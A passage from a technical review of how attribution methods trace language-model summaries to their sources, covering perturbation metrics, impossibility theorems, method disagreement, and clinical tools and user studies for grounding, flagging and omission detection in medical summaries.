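| Deleted | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Rewritten by a Pythia model | 1.3–2.6% | 0.4–1.3% |

People usually summarise documents with off-the-shelf models, so the middle column is the relevant one. The test altered a large part of each short review, so hiding a few words in a long record should be less disruptive.

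Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's solution is to replace the top-ranked tokens with fluent text. A second language model, the editor, fills the gaps to change the first model's answer. They start with the top 10% of tokens and add 10% at a time, up to half the text. A ranking is better if the editor needs fewer tokens to change the answer.

With the smallest Pythia editor, plain gradients needed 33.5% of the tokens in one set of film reviews, and erasing single tokens needed 35.5%. Integrated gradients needed 45.7%, slightly more than the 44.6% for random tokens. In a test on news topics, all the methods were close to random. These results seem to contradict those for BART, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five integration steps and a baseline of zeros, and their models classified texts. A method's success on one model and task is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

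Changing the warfarin dose in a patient record's medication list is a simple form of fluent replacement. The altered record still looks ordinary, so the objection about unfamiliar input hardly applies.

### Soft perturbation and what it rewards

Another approach is to blank out tokens at random, with probabilities based on their scores, instead of cutting the list at a fixed number. Normalised soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) and normalised soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) both work this way. Huang and Chan describe each token as having a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$, so important tokens usually stay, while Soft-NC keeps it with probability $1-s_i$, so they are usually blanked. Blanking a token replaces its embedding with a vector of zeros.

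The measures then compare the model's predictions before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

This is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. Let $H_0$ be the distance when every token is blank, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when the important tokens tend to stay, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go. Then

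$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\,H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

If these distances are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, Soft-NS is 0.75 and Soft-NC is 0.5. Higher is better for both.

Soft perturbation has the advantage of using all the scores, but it only partly addresses the objection about unfamiliar input. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text.

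It also introduces a bias. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings and the ratios between the scores are identical, but in the Soft-NS test the first method keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 0.6. The first method will usually do better only because the model receives more of the text. It has the same advantage on Soft-NC, where it removes more words.

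Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6. The order of the tokens stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

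Their figures for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B show how serious the bias was. The insertion test in the last column restores words in ranked order and measures how often the model's answer still differs from the original, so a lower score is better in that column.

| Method | Words kept on average | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS | Insertion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.172 |
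| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 | 0.134 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.128 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.085 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.083 |

The original Soft-NS ranks these methods in almost the reverse order of the insertion test. The corrected version ranks random scores last, as it should. This is a strong reason to disregard rankings from the uncorrected measures, including the large lead that Pramanik and colleagues report for HETA.

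Averaged over Huang and Chan's five datasets, the corrected results are:

| Method | Soft-NS, Llama | Soft-NS, Mistral | Soft-NC, Llama | Soft-NC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
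| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

Every method beats random scores on Soft-NS, but several lose to them on Soft-NC. On Llama, random scores beat attention, value zeroing and ReAGent. On Mistral, they beat input times gradient and the plain gradient. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they beat DeepLIFT, input times gradient and integrated gradients. As with BART's scattered masks, blanking words at random does so much damage that a test that removes words barely separates a good choice of words from a bad one.

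The ranking of methods also depends on whether the model can redirect its attention once words are missing. When Huang and Chan held Llama's attention weights at their original values, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh on Soft-NC and value zeroing came first. Both tests are reasonable. Scores with free attention include the effect of the model's adjustment to the damaged text, while scores with fixed attention mostly isolate what each word contributed under the original attention pattern.

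### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone can infer from an attribution score how a model would behave if an input changed slightly. They consider the practical questions of whether raising a feature, such as a loan applicant's credit score, would raise or lower the output, and whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray.

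Their theorem covers every method that combines completeness, described earlier for integrated gradients, with linearity. Linearity means that if features do not interact in a model, each one gets the score it would have alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For any rule that answers such a question from a feature's scores alone, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

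Sensitivity is the rate of correct answers when the behaviour in question is present, and specificity is the rate when it is absent. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so the rule is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

To see why, suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1, and integrated gradients gives that feature a score of 0.5. By completeness, the score equals the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The output may have risen steadily from 0 to 0.5, or climbed to 0.8 halfway and then fallen back to 0.5. The score is the same in both cases, but raising the feature slightly would increase the output in the first and decrease it in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any sufficiently flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, contains such pairs.

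This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables, three of images and none of text. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient method sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

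Even under these theorems, attribution works for linear models, and a plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. One can also answer the question directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. In one of the paper's examples, with ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of the cases in which the model responds.

Someone tracing a summary usually asks about a large change, such as whether the word would still appear if a given line were deleted. The theorems do not directly address that question, but the earlier examples of identical Shapley values show that scores alone may not answer it. Deleting the line and checking the word answers it directly and takes only one run of the model.

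Nguyen points out that integrated gradients is not complete on mixture-of-experts models, so the theorem does not apply to it there. This does not show that the scores are more trustworthy on those models.

### When two methods disagree

In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) compared DeepLIFT, LIME, attention and a gradient version of SHAP on two summarisers, BART on XSum and PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail. They used 500 articles from each collection and combined the token scores into sentence scores. The four methods differed significantly in which sentences they identified as important and how they ranked them.

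To address this, they group similar sentences into segments, summarise each segment separately and explain those summaries instead. Agreement rose significantly, but the new explanations do not apply to the original summary because the model writes different summaries from different inputs.

Some of the improvement may also be arithmetic. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that agreement on the top-ranked tokens generally rises as the number of tokens compared approaches the length of the text. Two methods that each pick three sentences at random will share 15% of their choices on average when picking from 20 sentences, and 60% when picking from a segment of five.

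Disagreement can come from biases in the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two BERT-type classifiers on 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with randomly assigned labels. No position or token could predict the label, so an unbiased method would not consistently favour any. On the newer classifier, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. A similar bias in a summariser could make the opening of a record look important whatever it contained.

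Kamp and colleagues also found that the method whose explanations differed most from the others was the most biased. A method that disagrees with the rest therefore deserves more suspicion. Agreement is weaker evidence that methods are unbiased, because similar methods can share a bias.

There may also be no single correct ranking. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) argues that several rankings can be faithful to the same model, in which case comparing methods with each other would make them look worse than they are. It recommends trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match their intuition, but such judgements show only whether an explanation looks plausible. When two methods choose different sentences, removing each sentence in turn is a better way to decide between them.

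*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two closely correlated features with equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. It proves that for any model that ranks one above the other, an equally accurate model ranks them the other way round. In simulations, the order flipped about half the time. The simulations used numerical data, but two lines of a record that repeat the same diagnosis are in a similar position, so a reader should not give much weight to which one ranks higher.

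### Stability when the wording changes

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes whenever someone rewords the source. Pramanik and colleagues tested for this by turning active sentences into passive ones, matching up the corresponding words and calculating the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. HETA's scores were more consistent than those of the other methods they tested, and changed least when they added small random noise to the embeddings.

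They also varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as the amount of randomness. On Llama-3.1-70B, HETA's results on their three quality measures changed by at most 0.8%, while those of the other methods changed by 2.1% to 3.4%. Two of those measures are the uncorrected Soft-NC and Soft-NS, so although the test results were stable, they may still be wrong.

Stability has to be interpreted together with the showing and removing tests, because a method that always gave the first word of a document the highest score would be perfectly stable but useless. A change in the scores may also be correct, because the model may rely on different words after a sentence is reworded. The rewording test used questions about short stories, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to summaries.

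### A minimum check

Before showing anyone the highlighted source of a summary word, one should run at least the following check on a sample of source-dependent words:

1. **Set a random baseline.** Pick the same number of sentences at random, at least five times. For news or other texts that put the main points first, try the opening sentences as well.
2. **Run a showing test.** Give the model only the top-ranked sentences and compare the word's probability with the random picks.
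3. **Run a removing test.** Delete those sentences from the full source and make the same comparison. If the source repeats a fact, delete every sentence that states it.
4. **Repeat with a second method of a different kind**, such as occlusion after integrated gradients. If the two choose different sentences, test both choices.

With five random picks, the showing and removing tests take 12 model runs per word for the first method. Testing whole sentences is safer than testing scattered tokens, and where a single number or name matters, a plausible replacement is better than a mask. As Nguyen advises, the tests should alter only text that was eligible for a score and measure the quantity that the scores explain.

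If the chosen sentences do no better than random ones in either test, there is no good reason to highlight them. If they pass only the showing test, an interface can present them as enough to produce the word, but not as its only source. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends publishing the assumptions behind a set of scores along with the scores, and these test results should be published with them.

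## Tracing clinical summaries and flagging weakly grounded sentences

Most of the evidence so far comes from news articles, which are short and contain little repetition. Hospital records are long, and doctors write little of the text from scratch. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient progress notes in which only 18% of the text was typed by hand, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates.

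Cahoon and colleagues built a program called TRACE that removes templates and duplicated text. It removed 47% of the text in the charts of 1,000 patients, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. Running such a program before attribution would save a lot of computation and remove some of the repeated facts that distort leave-one-out scores. But TRACE ignores matches shorter than 50 characters, so it would not remove a short line such as "warfarin 5 mg daily" when that line is repeated by itself.

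Repetition also makes removal tests harder to run. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes of medical consultations and found that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When they tried to delete every trace of a chosen fact, a panel of language models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the rejected attempts left the fact somewhere in the note or made the note read unnaturally.

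A clinical summary can draw on the right passage and still get its meaning wrong by changing one small word. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists such errors by GPT-4. One summary reported an eye-movement test for dizziness as positive when it was negative. Another gave the interim plan from a shift handover as the final plan. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, describe a summary that changed "severe" narrowing of a heart valve to "moderate". In each case, a perfect source link would take the reader to the right line, but the reader would still have to notice the difference.

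### ClinTrace step by step

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ClinTrace, which is designed to use a model's attention weights to cite sources for each summary sentence and score how well the sentence is grounded in the source. It needs no extra training or second model.

1. Split the source into sentences. If the source includes an image, treat it as one more unit.
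2. For each summary token $t$, average the attention weights over all layers $\ell$ and heads $h$:
$$\bar a_t = \text{mean}_{\ell,h}\, A_t^{(\ell,h)}$$
3. Add up these averages within each source sentence $S$. Assign the token to the sentence with the largest total, and keep that total as the token's confidence:
$$\hat s(t) = \arg\max_S \sum_{i \in S} \bar a_t(i), \qquad c_t = \max_S \sum_{i \in S} \bar a_t(i)$$
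4. Let the tokens vote. The summary sentence cites every source sentence that wins at least a share $\tau$ of its tokens.
5. Combine the confidences into a groundedness score, for example by taking their mean over the tokens of summary sentence $g$:
$$\phi(g) = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{t \in g} c_t$$
6. Withhold any sentence whose score is below a chosen threshold, so that a clinician can review it.

Suppose a summary sentence has ten tokens, with six attributed to the medication list, three to the line about the INR and one to a line about diet. With $\tau = 0.3$, the sentence would cite the medication list and the INR line.

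The groundedness scores are surprisingly small. One radiology report in the paper has four sentences, and the best-grounded sentence of its summary scores 0.035. Even if each of the four source sentences had received that much attention, together they would have received only 14% of the total. The other 86% or more must have gone to the instruction, the earlier summary words and special tokens.

A sentence's score therefore depends heavily on how much text the model can attend to besides the source, and this amount grows as the summary gets longer. In all four published examples, the scores fall from the start of the summary to the end, with small exceptions. Later sentences may contain more inventions, but they would tend to score lower even if they were all sound. Ranking sentences by position would have been a useful comparison, but Yan and colleagues compared the scores only with text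 similarity and random numbers.

### How well the citations matched

Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on 3,265 documents: 1,603 chest X-ray reports from the public MIMIC-CXR collection and 1,662 online doctor-patient dialogues, 257 of which included an image. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model fine-tuned on medical data, wrote the summaries. For the text-only documents, the citations compared with the reference labels as follows:

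| Model | Source | Text F1 | Exact match | Text F1 when the model cites for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | X-ray reports | 92.2 | 75.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dialogues | 88.5 | 60.6 | 34.1 |
| HuatuoGPT | X-ray reports | 97.2 | 92.2 | 32.6 |
| HuatuoGPT | Dialogues | 94.1 | 58.2 | 41.9 |

F1 combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of correct source sentences that are cited. About four in ten sentences in the dialogue summaries failed the stricter exact-match test because they had at least one wrong or missing citation.

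To create the reference labels, Claude Opus 4.6 read the source and one summary sentence, then listed the source sentences that the summary sentence drew on. It could not see the inner workings of the model that wrote the summary, so the labels record which source sentences support or resemble the summary sentence. A high F1 therefore means that ClinTrace usually helps a reader find a relevant source sentence. Yan and colleagues checked 100 of the labels by hand but give no agreement rate.

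ClinTrace's large lead is also partly due to weak baselines. Random citations scored between 27 and 31, and the models' own citations were often hardly better. The other baselines matched sentences using the models' own encoders or CLIP, a model that pairs images with captions. A model designed for sentence similarity might have done much better. Yan and colleagues used one when they tested the groundedness scores, but not in this comparison.

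### What withholding catches

To test the groundedness scores, Yan and colleagues had Claude label summary sentences as supported, partially supported or unsupported, and counted the last two groups as unfaithful. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful sentence scores lower than a randomly chosen faithful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The attention signal scored 0.767 for HuatuoGPT and 0.586 for Qwen. Text similarity, measured between each summary sentence and its closest match in the source, scored 0.764 and 0.697. The attention signal was therefore about as good as this low-compute check for HuatuoGPT and clearly worse for Qwen.

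The Qwen figure is also inflated. Yan and colleagues tried six rules for combining the token confidences and reported the best one for each model, which was the mean for HuatuoGPT and the maximum for Qwen. With the mean, Qwen's AUROC was 0.518, almost the same as guessing. A hospital would have to choose the rule before seeing the results, preferably using a separate set of labelled summaries.

The practical question is how many errors withholding would stop. Of 3,000 HuatuoGPT sentences, 1,150 were not fully supported. The published percentages give these approximate counts:

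| Sentences withheld | Faulty ones withheld | Sound ones withheld | Faulty ones still shown | Supported share of what is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,150 | 61.7% |
| 600 | 492 | 108 | 658 | 72.6% |
| 1,200 | 732 | 468 | 418 | 76.8% |
| 1,800 | 915 | 885 | 235 | 80.4% |

Of the first 600 sentences withheld, the lowest-scoring fifth, 82% are faulty. Only 40% of the next 600 are faulty, so most of the benefit comes from withholding the first fifth. After that step, more than a quarter of the sentences still shown are not fully supported. Withholding helped little for Qwen. The supported share rose from 62.2% to at most about 65% while at least 40% of the sentences remained, and it fell below 62.2% when fewer than 20% remained.

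Some of the sentences labelled faulty are harmless. In two of the published Qwen examples, Claude labelled the heading "IMPRESSION:" as unsupported, though both headings had high groundedness scores. Yan and colleagues say the scores are high because Qwen attended to the instruction, which asks for an impression section. But their formula counts only attention to source sentences, so this explanation fits only if their code treated the instruction as part of the source. Such headings would lower Qwen's AUROC, and dropping them before scoring would be easy.

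Yan and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning makes attention more useful for detecting errors. But their two models differ in more than fine-tuning, because HuatuoGPT is built on Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model than Qwen3. Comparing HuatuoGPT with Qwen2.5-VL would be a fairer test.

### Correct citations on faulty sentences

HuatuoGPT's correctly cited sentences were faithful 63% of the time, against 42% for the others. The remaining 37% of the 2,477 correctly cited sentences, or roughly 900, were not fully supported, and they made up most of the model's unfaithful sentences. The count is approximate because the two rates imply a slightly lower overall share of faithful sentences than the published 61.7%.

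For example, one X-ray report describes fluid around both lungs, which had decreased on the right and was unchanged on the left. The Qwen summary merges these findings into "stable or decreased" and omits which side was improving. The relevant lines in the report are easy to identify, but an interface that shows a citation as a mark of approval would mislead the reader here.

### What a removal test would add

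Yan and colleagues acknowledge that attention-based attribution is correlational. They never altered a source to see whether the summary depended on the lines ClinTrace cited. This is the main gap in the evidence because researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's output.

The removal test described earlier would fill this gap. If deleting random lines lowered a summary sentence's probability as much as deleting the cited ones, the citations would still help readers find relevant text, but they would not describe what the model used.

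The groundedness score needs a different test, which recomputes the model's probability for the sentence without the source. One published summary includes the claim that a patient's skin condition is often linked to PCOS, a hormonal disorder, "which may explain infertility". The dialogue mentions infertility but not PCOS, and the sentence has the lowest score in its summary. If its probability hardly changed without the dialogue, the model probably supplied the link from training or from its own earlier words. If deleting only the exchange about infertility made the probability fall sharply, that exchange prompted the invention, and the low score failed to reflect its influence.

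Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, ran a causal test of this kind on clinical summarisers, though not on an attribution method. They made pairs of hospital records that were identical except that one included an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility. They then counted how often the diagnosis appeared in the altered record's summary but not in its twin's. For their main model, Gemma-4-26B, this happened in 24.6% of pairs when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The added words are the likely cause because the records differed in nothing else, though chance variation between runs could account for some cases.

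The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, so a check for support would pass them, since the record mentions it. A clinician reviewed 24 of the pairs and judged that 14 of the inserted diagnoses were real examples of an open diagnosis that the patient's record did not justify. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Standard quality scores did not detect the difference. A hospital could use the same design to test ClinTrace by checking whether it cites the inserted line whenever the diagnosis appears in the summary.

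### Generated citations and separate fact-checks

Other clinical systems mostly identify source text that supports the summary, without showing whether that text influenced it. *LCDS* (2025) describes a discharge-summary system that numbers every sentence in the record. GPT-4o then lists the numbers of the record sentences that support each sentence of the finished summary, and clicking on a summary sentence highlights the supporting sentences.

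*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025) compares three ways of producing citations when a model answers patients' questions from hospital notes. The model can cite as it writes, add citations afterwards, or receive a chosen set of sentences and write only from those. The third tells us the most about which source sentences caused the answer, because the model cannot have copied from parts of the note it never received.

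That dataset led to a shared task with better reference labels than ClinTrace had. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the task has 167 cases in which each sentence of a clinician's answer is matched to the note sentences that support it. However, it covers short answers, not summaries of whole admissions.

Scoring rules can also fail to credit correct citations. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, counts a citation only if the cited sentence supports the output on its own. In the earlier example, neither creatinine result supports "risen" without the other, so a system that correctly cited both might get no credit.

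*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) is a separate fact-checker that works on the finished summary. It breaks the summary into simple claims, retrieves the most relevant facts from the patient's record for each one, and uses a language model to check whether those facts support it. In one summary, the claim that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock" failed because the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. A source link based on the word "intubated" would have looked correct even though the stated reason was wrong.

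The test of VeriFact covered 13,290 statements about 100 patients, and three clinicians judged each statement. VeriFact agreed with the final human labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. The clinicians agreed much less about errors, with only 34% agreement on claims from machine-written summaries that at least one of them had marked "not supported". If that figure averages over pairs of clinicians, it is about what one would see when one clinician objects and the other two do not. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the statements that matter most.

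A fact-checker also does little to explain an error. Worledge and colleagues point out that finding a statement is wrong gives developers limited help in correcting the model's behaviour, because they need to know what led the model to write it.

### Flagging with a stated error rate

ClinTrace leaves the choice of threshold to the user. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set it from labelled examples. A language model scores how well the source supports each summary sentence, and the system flags scores at or below $\lambda$. They choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

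$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled documents, $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of them with at least one unflagged faulty sentence, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate. With 350 documents and $\alpha = 0.15$, at most 51 may contain a miss. The guarantee holds on average for new documents of the same kind, and only relative to the labels, which came from GPT-5.

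On X-ray reports, CARE flagged 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% of the faulty ones. ClinTrace caught only 43% of faulty sentences (492 of 1,150), but the comparison is unfair because it withheld 600 sentences and so could have caught at most 52%. Faulty sentences were much rarer in the summaries that Bedi and colleagues tested, at 6.6% on the X-ray reports. CARE queries a language model five times for each sentence, whereas ClinTrace reuses attention weights that the summariser has already computed.

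Flagging a sentence has a clear advantage over withholding it, because the reader still sees the text. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of ClinTrace's sentences would hide 108 sound ones, any of which could contain an allergy or a follow-up appointment. Bedi and colleagues also tested a rule that rejects whole summaries when support is doubtful, but meeting the same target required rejecting between 28% and 84% of them.

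### Finding what the summary left out

Omissions may be the more common problem. Kahl and colleagues collected written comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries by a tool built into their hospital's record system. The comments included 46 reports of missing information and five of hallucinated or wrong information. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, which examined tools that write consultation notes, found that they most often omitted psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms reported by the patient.

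Attribution scores cannot reveal these gaps, because each score is calculated for a token in the summary, and a missing allergy has no token there. A low score for a source line does not identify a gap either, because a summary should leave out most of the source, and the same fact may have come from another line.

Language models that review summaries also have difficulty detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave various reviewing set-ups pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single error, and measured how often the faulty note scored lower. The rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact had been removed, where 0.5 is chance. Performance improved when the models first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method still detected only 36.9% of notes with omissions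 and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) have clinicians list the key facts. Several language models then vote on whether the summary includes each one, and their verdicts agreed closely with a physician panel's (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). This method suits evaluating a system before release, but it would be too slow to use for every patient.

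Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, learn what belongs in a summary from summaries that doctors wrote in the past. They used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a small network to predict whether a doctor's summary would include the content of a given source sentence. For a new patient, the network ranks the source sentences by this predicted importance, and a language model checks the top $K$ against the machine-written summary $\hat B$. The candidate omissions are

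$$\mathcal{O}(\hat B) = \text{TopK}(\text{source}) \cap \{s : s \text{ is not covered by } \hat B\}$$

With $K = 100$, a check took under 20 seconds and cost between \$0.03 and \$0.13. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which system had proposed them:

| System | Candidates | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
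|---|---|---|---|
| OmitEHR | 250 | 141 | 71 |
| Language model ranks importance | 250 | 83 | 17 |

This is good evidence that past summaries are a useful guide to importance. But the clinicians agreed on only half of the 141, and nobody searched the full records for omissions that both systems had missed. A network trained this way may also learn doctors' oversights. If their summaries rarely mention psychosocial problems, it will rank those problems low.

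CARE guarantees a limit on missed omissions, but it can require the reader to check much of the source. It aims to leave at most 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average. This meant showing the reader 26% of the source sentences for X-ray reports and 62% for hospital-course summaries, so for the latter the clinician rereads most of the record.

### Explaining an omission

These systems find missing facts without explaining why the summariser dropped them. Panawenna (2025), in *Enhancing the Explainability of Transformer-Based Abstractive Summarization Models*, tries to do so with attribution scores. The method selects each source sentence $s$ whose average score is below the document's average:

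$$\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s}\alpha_t < \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the score of source token $t$ for the summary as a whole, and $n$ is the number of source tokens. It keeps only the sentences that contain a key phrase, then gives them to a language model along with the document and the summary. The model writes an explanation of what is missing and why.

Panawenna tested this on 50 medical research articles, measuring how many words the explanation shared with source sentences whose key phrases were missing from the summary. For one summariser, the overlap score rose from 0.185 without the attribution scores to 0.192 or 0.195 with them, depending on the attribution method. For a second summariser, the score fell from 0.173 to 0.167 with one method and did not change with the other. The test also checks only whether the explanation identifies what was left out,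 not whether it gives the right reason. The attribution scores show the language model that the summariser gave a sentence little weight, but the reason it then states is a guess that no one has tested.

Some facts are missing from a summary simply because the model never received them, which is easy to check. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output together, and 27 of the doctors' comments concerned such limits. One doctor reported that the tool had summarised only two notes. Newer models accept far more text, but a hospital may still select or shorten notes before sending them, so anyone investigating a missing fact should first check that the model received it.

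## Whether source links help clinicians judge a summary

Source links and warning flags are useful only if they help clinicians judge a summary more accurately. Many studies instead measure whether an explanation increases clinicians' trust in a system, but more trust is an improvement only when the output is reliable.

### More trust and well-placed trust

Clinicians' trust is well placed, or calibrated, when they rely on correct statements and doubt wrong ones. In the following invented example, a doctor judges 100 summary statements, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, using three versions of an interface:

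| Version | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted | Wrong statements caught | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 80 | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| Links that mainly reassure | 88 | 8 | 2 | 90 |
| Links that help with checking | 88 | 2 | 8 | 96 |

The reassuring links would look like a success in most studies, because the doctor accepts more of the summary and makes more correct judgements than without links. But the doctor also misses eight errors instead of five.

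To test whether source links help clinicians judge a summary, researchers have to include wrong statements and know which ones they are. They should count the errors that clinicians catch, the errors they miss and the correct statements they accept. They should also measure time, because a doctor who rereads the whole record may catch every error but gains little from having a summary. Researchers should count omissions separately, since an allergy missing from the summary has no sentence to click on. The fairest comparison randomly assigns clinicians to read the same summaries with or without links.

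### The click-to-inspect study

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a design in which clicking a summary sentence opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. Many clinicians would probably like to have this.

The participants were 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians. Each spent about 30 minutes on a video call, using summaries of synthetic patient charts and thinking aloud. One chart described an emergency visit for an ankle injury, and the other covered several years of outpatient care. Participants could check as many sentences as they liked.

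Participants gave the interface an average score of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave a score of 9 or 10 and six gave 6 or lower, for a net promoter score of 35. Participants said that one click took less effort than searching a long note, and that they wanted to check only important or unexpected statements.

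This is good evidence that the interface is easy to use. But the study was a formative evaluation, designed to improve the product, and had no comparison group. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure checking time, checking accuracy or the detection of unsupported statements. A participant could have clicked on a wrong statement, accepted it and still given the interface the highest rating.

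The links also have weaknesses that a usability score does not measure. The system uses a sentence-embedding model to find the most similar sentence in the note, and marks the match as verified if the similarity is at least 0.70, so a summary that changes "severe" narrowing of a heart valve to "moderate" could easily pass. The interface also shows only one source sentence at a time, so it could not display both creatinine results behind "risen".

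### Time and accuracy in chart review

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, measured some of what the usability study did not. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had a machine-written summary with references to the source notes.

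| | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Average accuracy | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time. With so few physicians, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. That share fell to 51.7% for questions about doses of diuretics, which remove excess fluid, and to 27.6% for questions about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. The physicians may have been more careful with prescribing questions, or the summaries may have answered those questions less fully. The physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the page to find them. Since every summary had references, the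 study cannot show whether they improved the physicians' judgement.

Links may save less time than users expect. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 machine-drafted reports that paired text with charts. They found the pairing useful for locating information, but the review took as long as before because they were still responsible for checking everything.

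A quick human review can also leave errors in place. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians had 10 minutes to review the record and 3 minutes to edit a draft. The machine's drafts needed less editing than those by physicians, but evaluators perceived more invented content in the machine's drafts after they were edited. Most of it was not severe, and the time limits may have been stricter than in normal practice.

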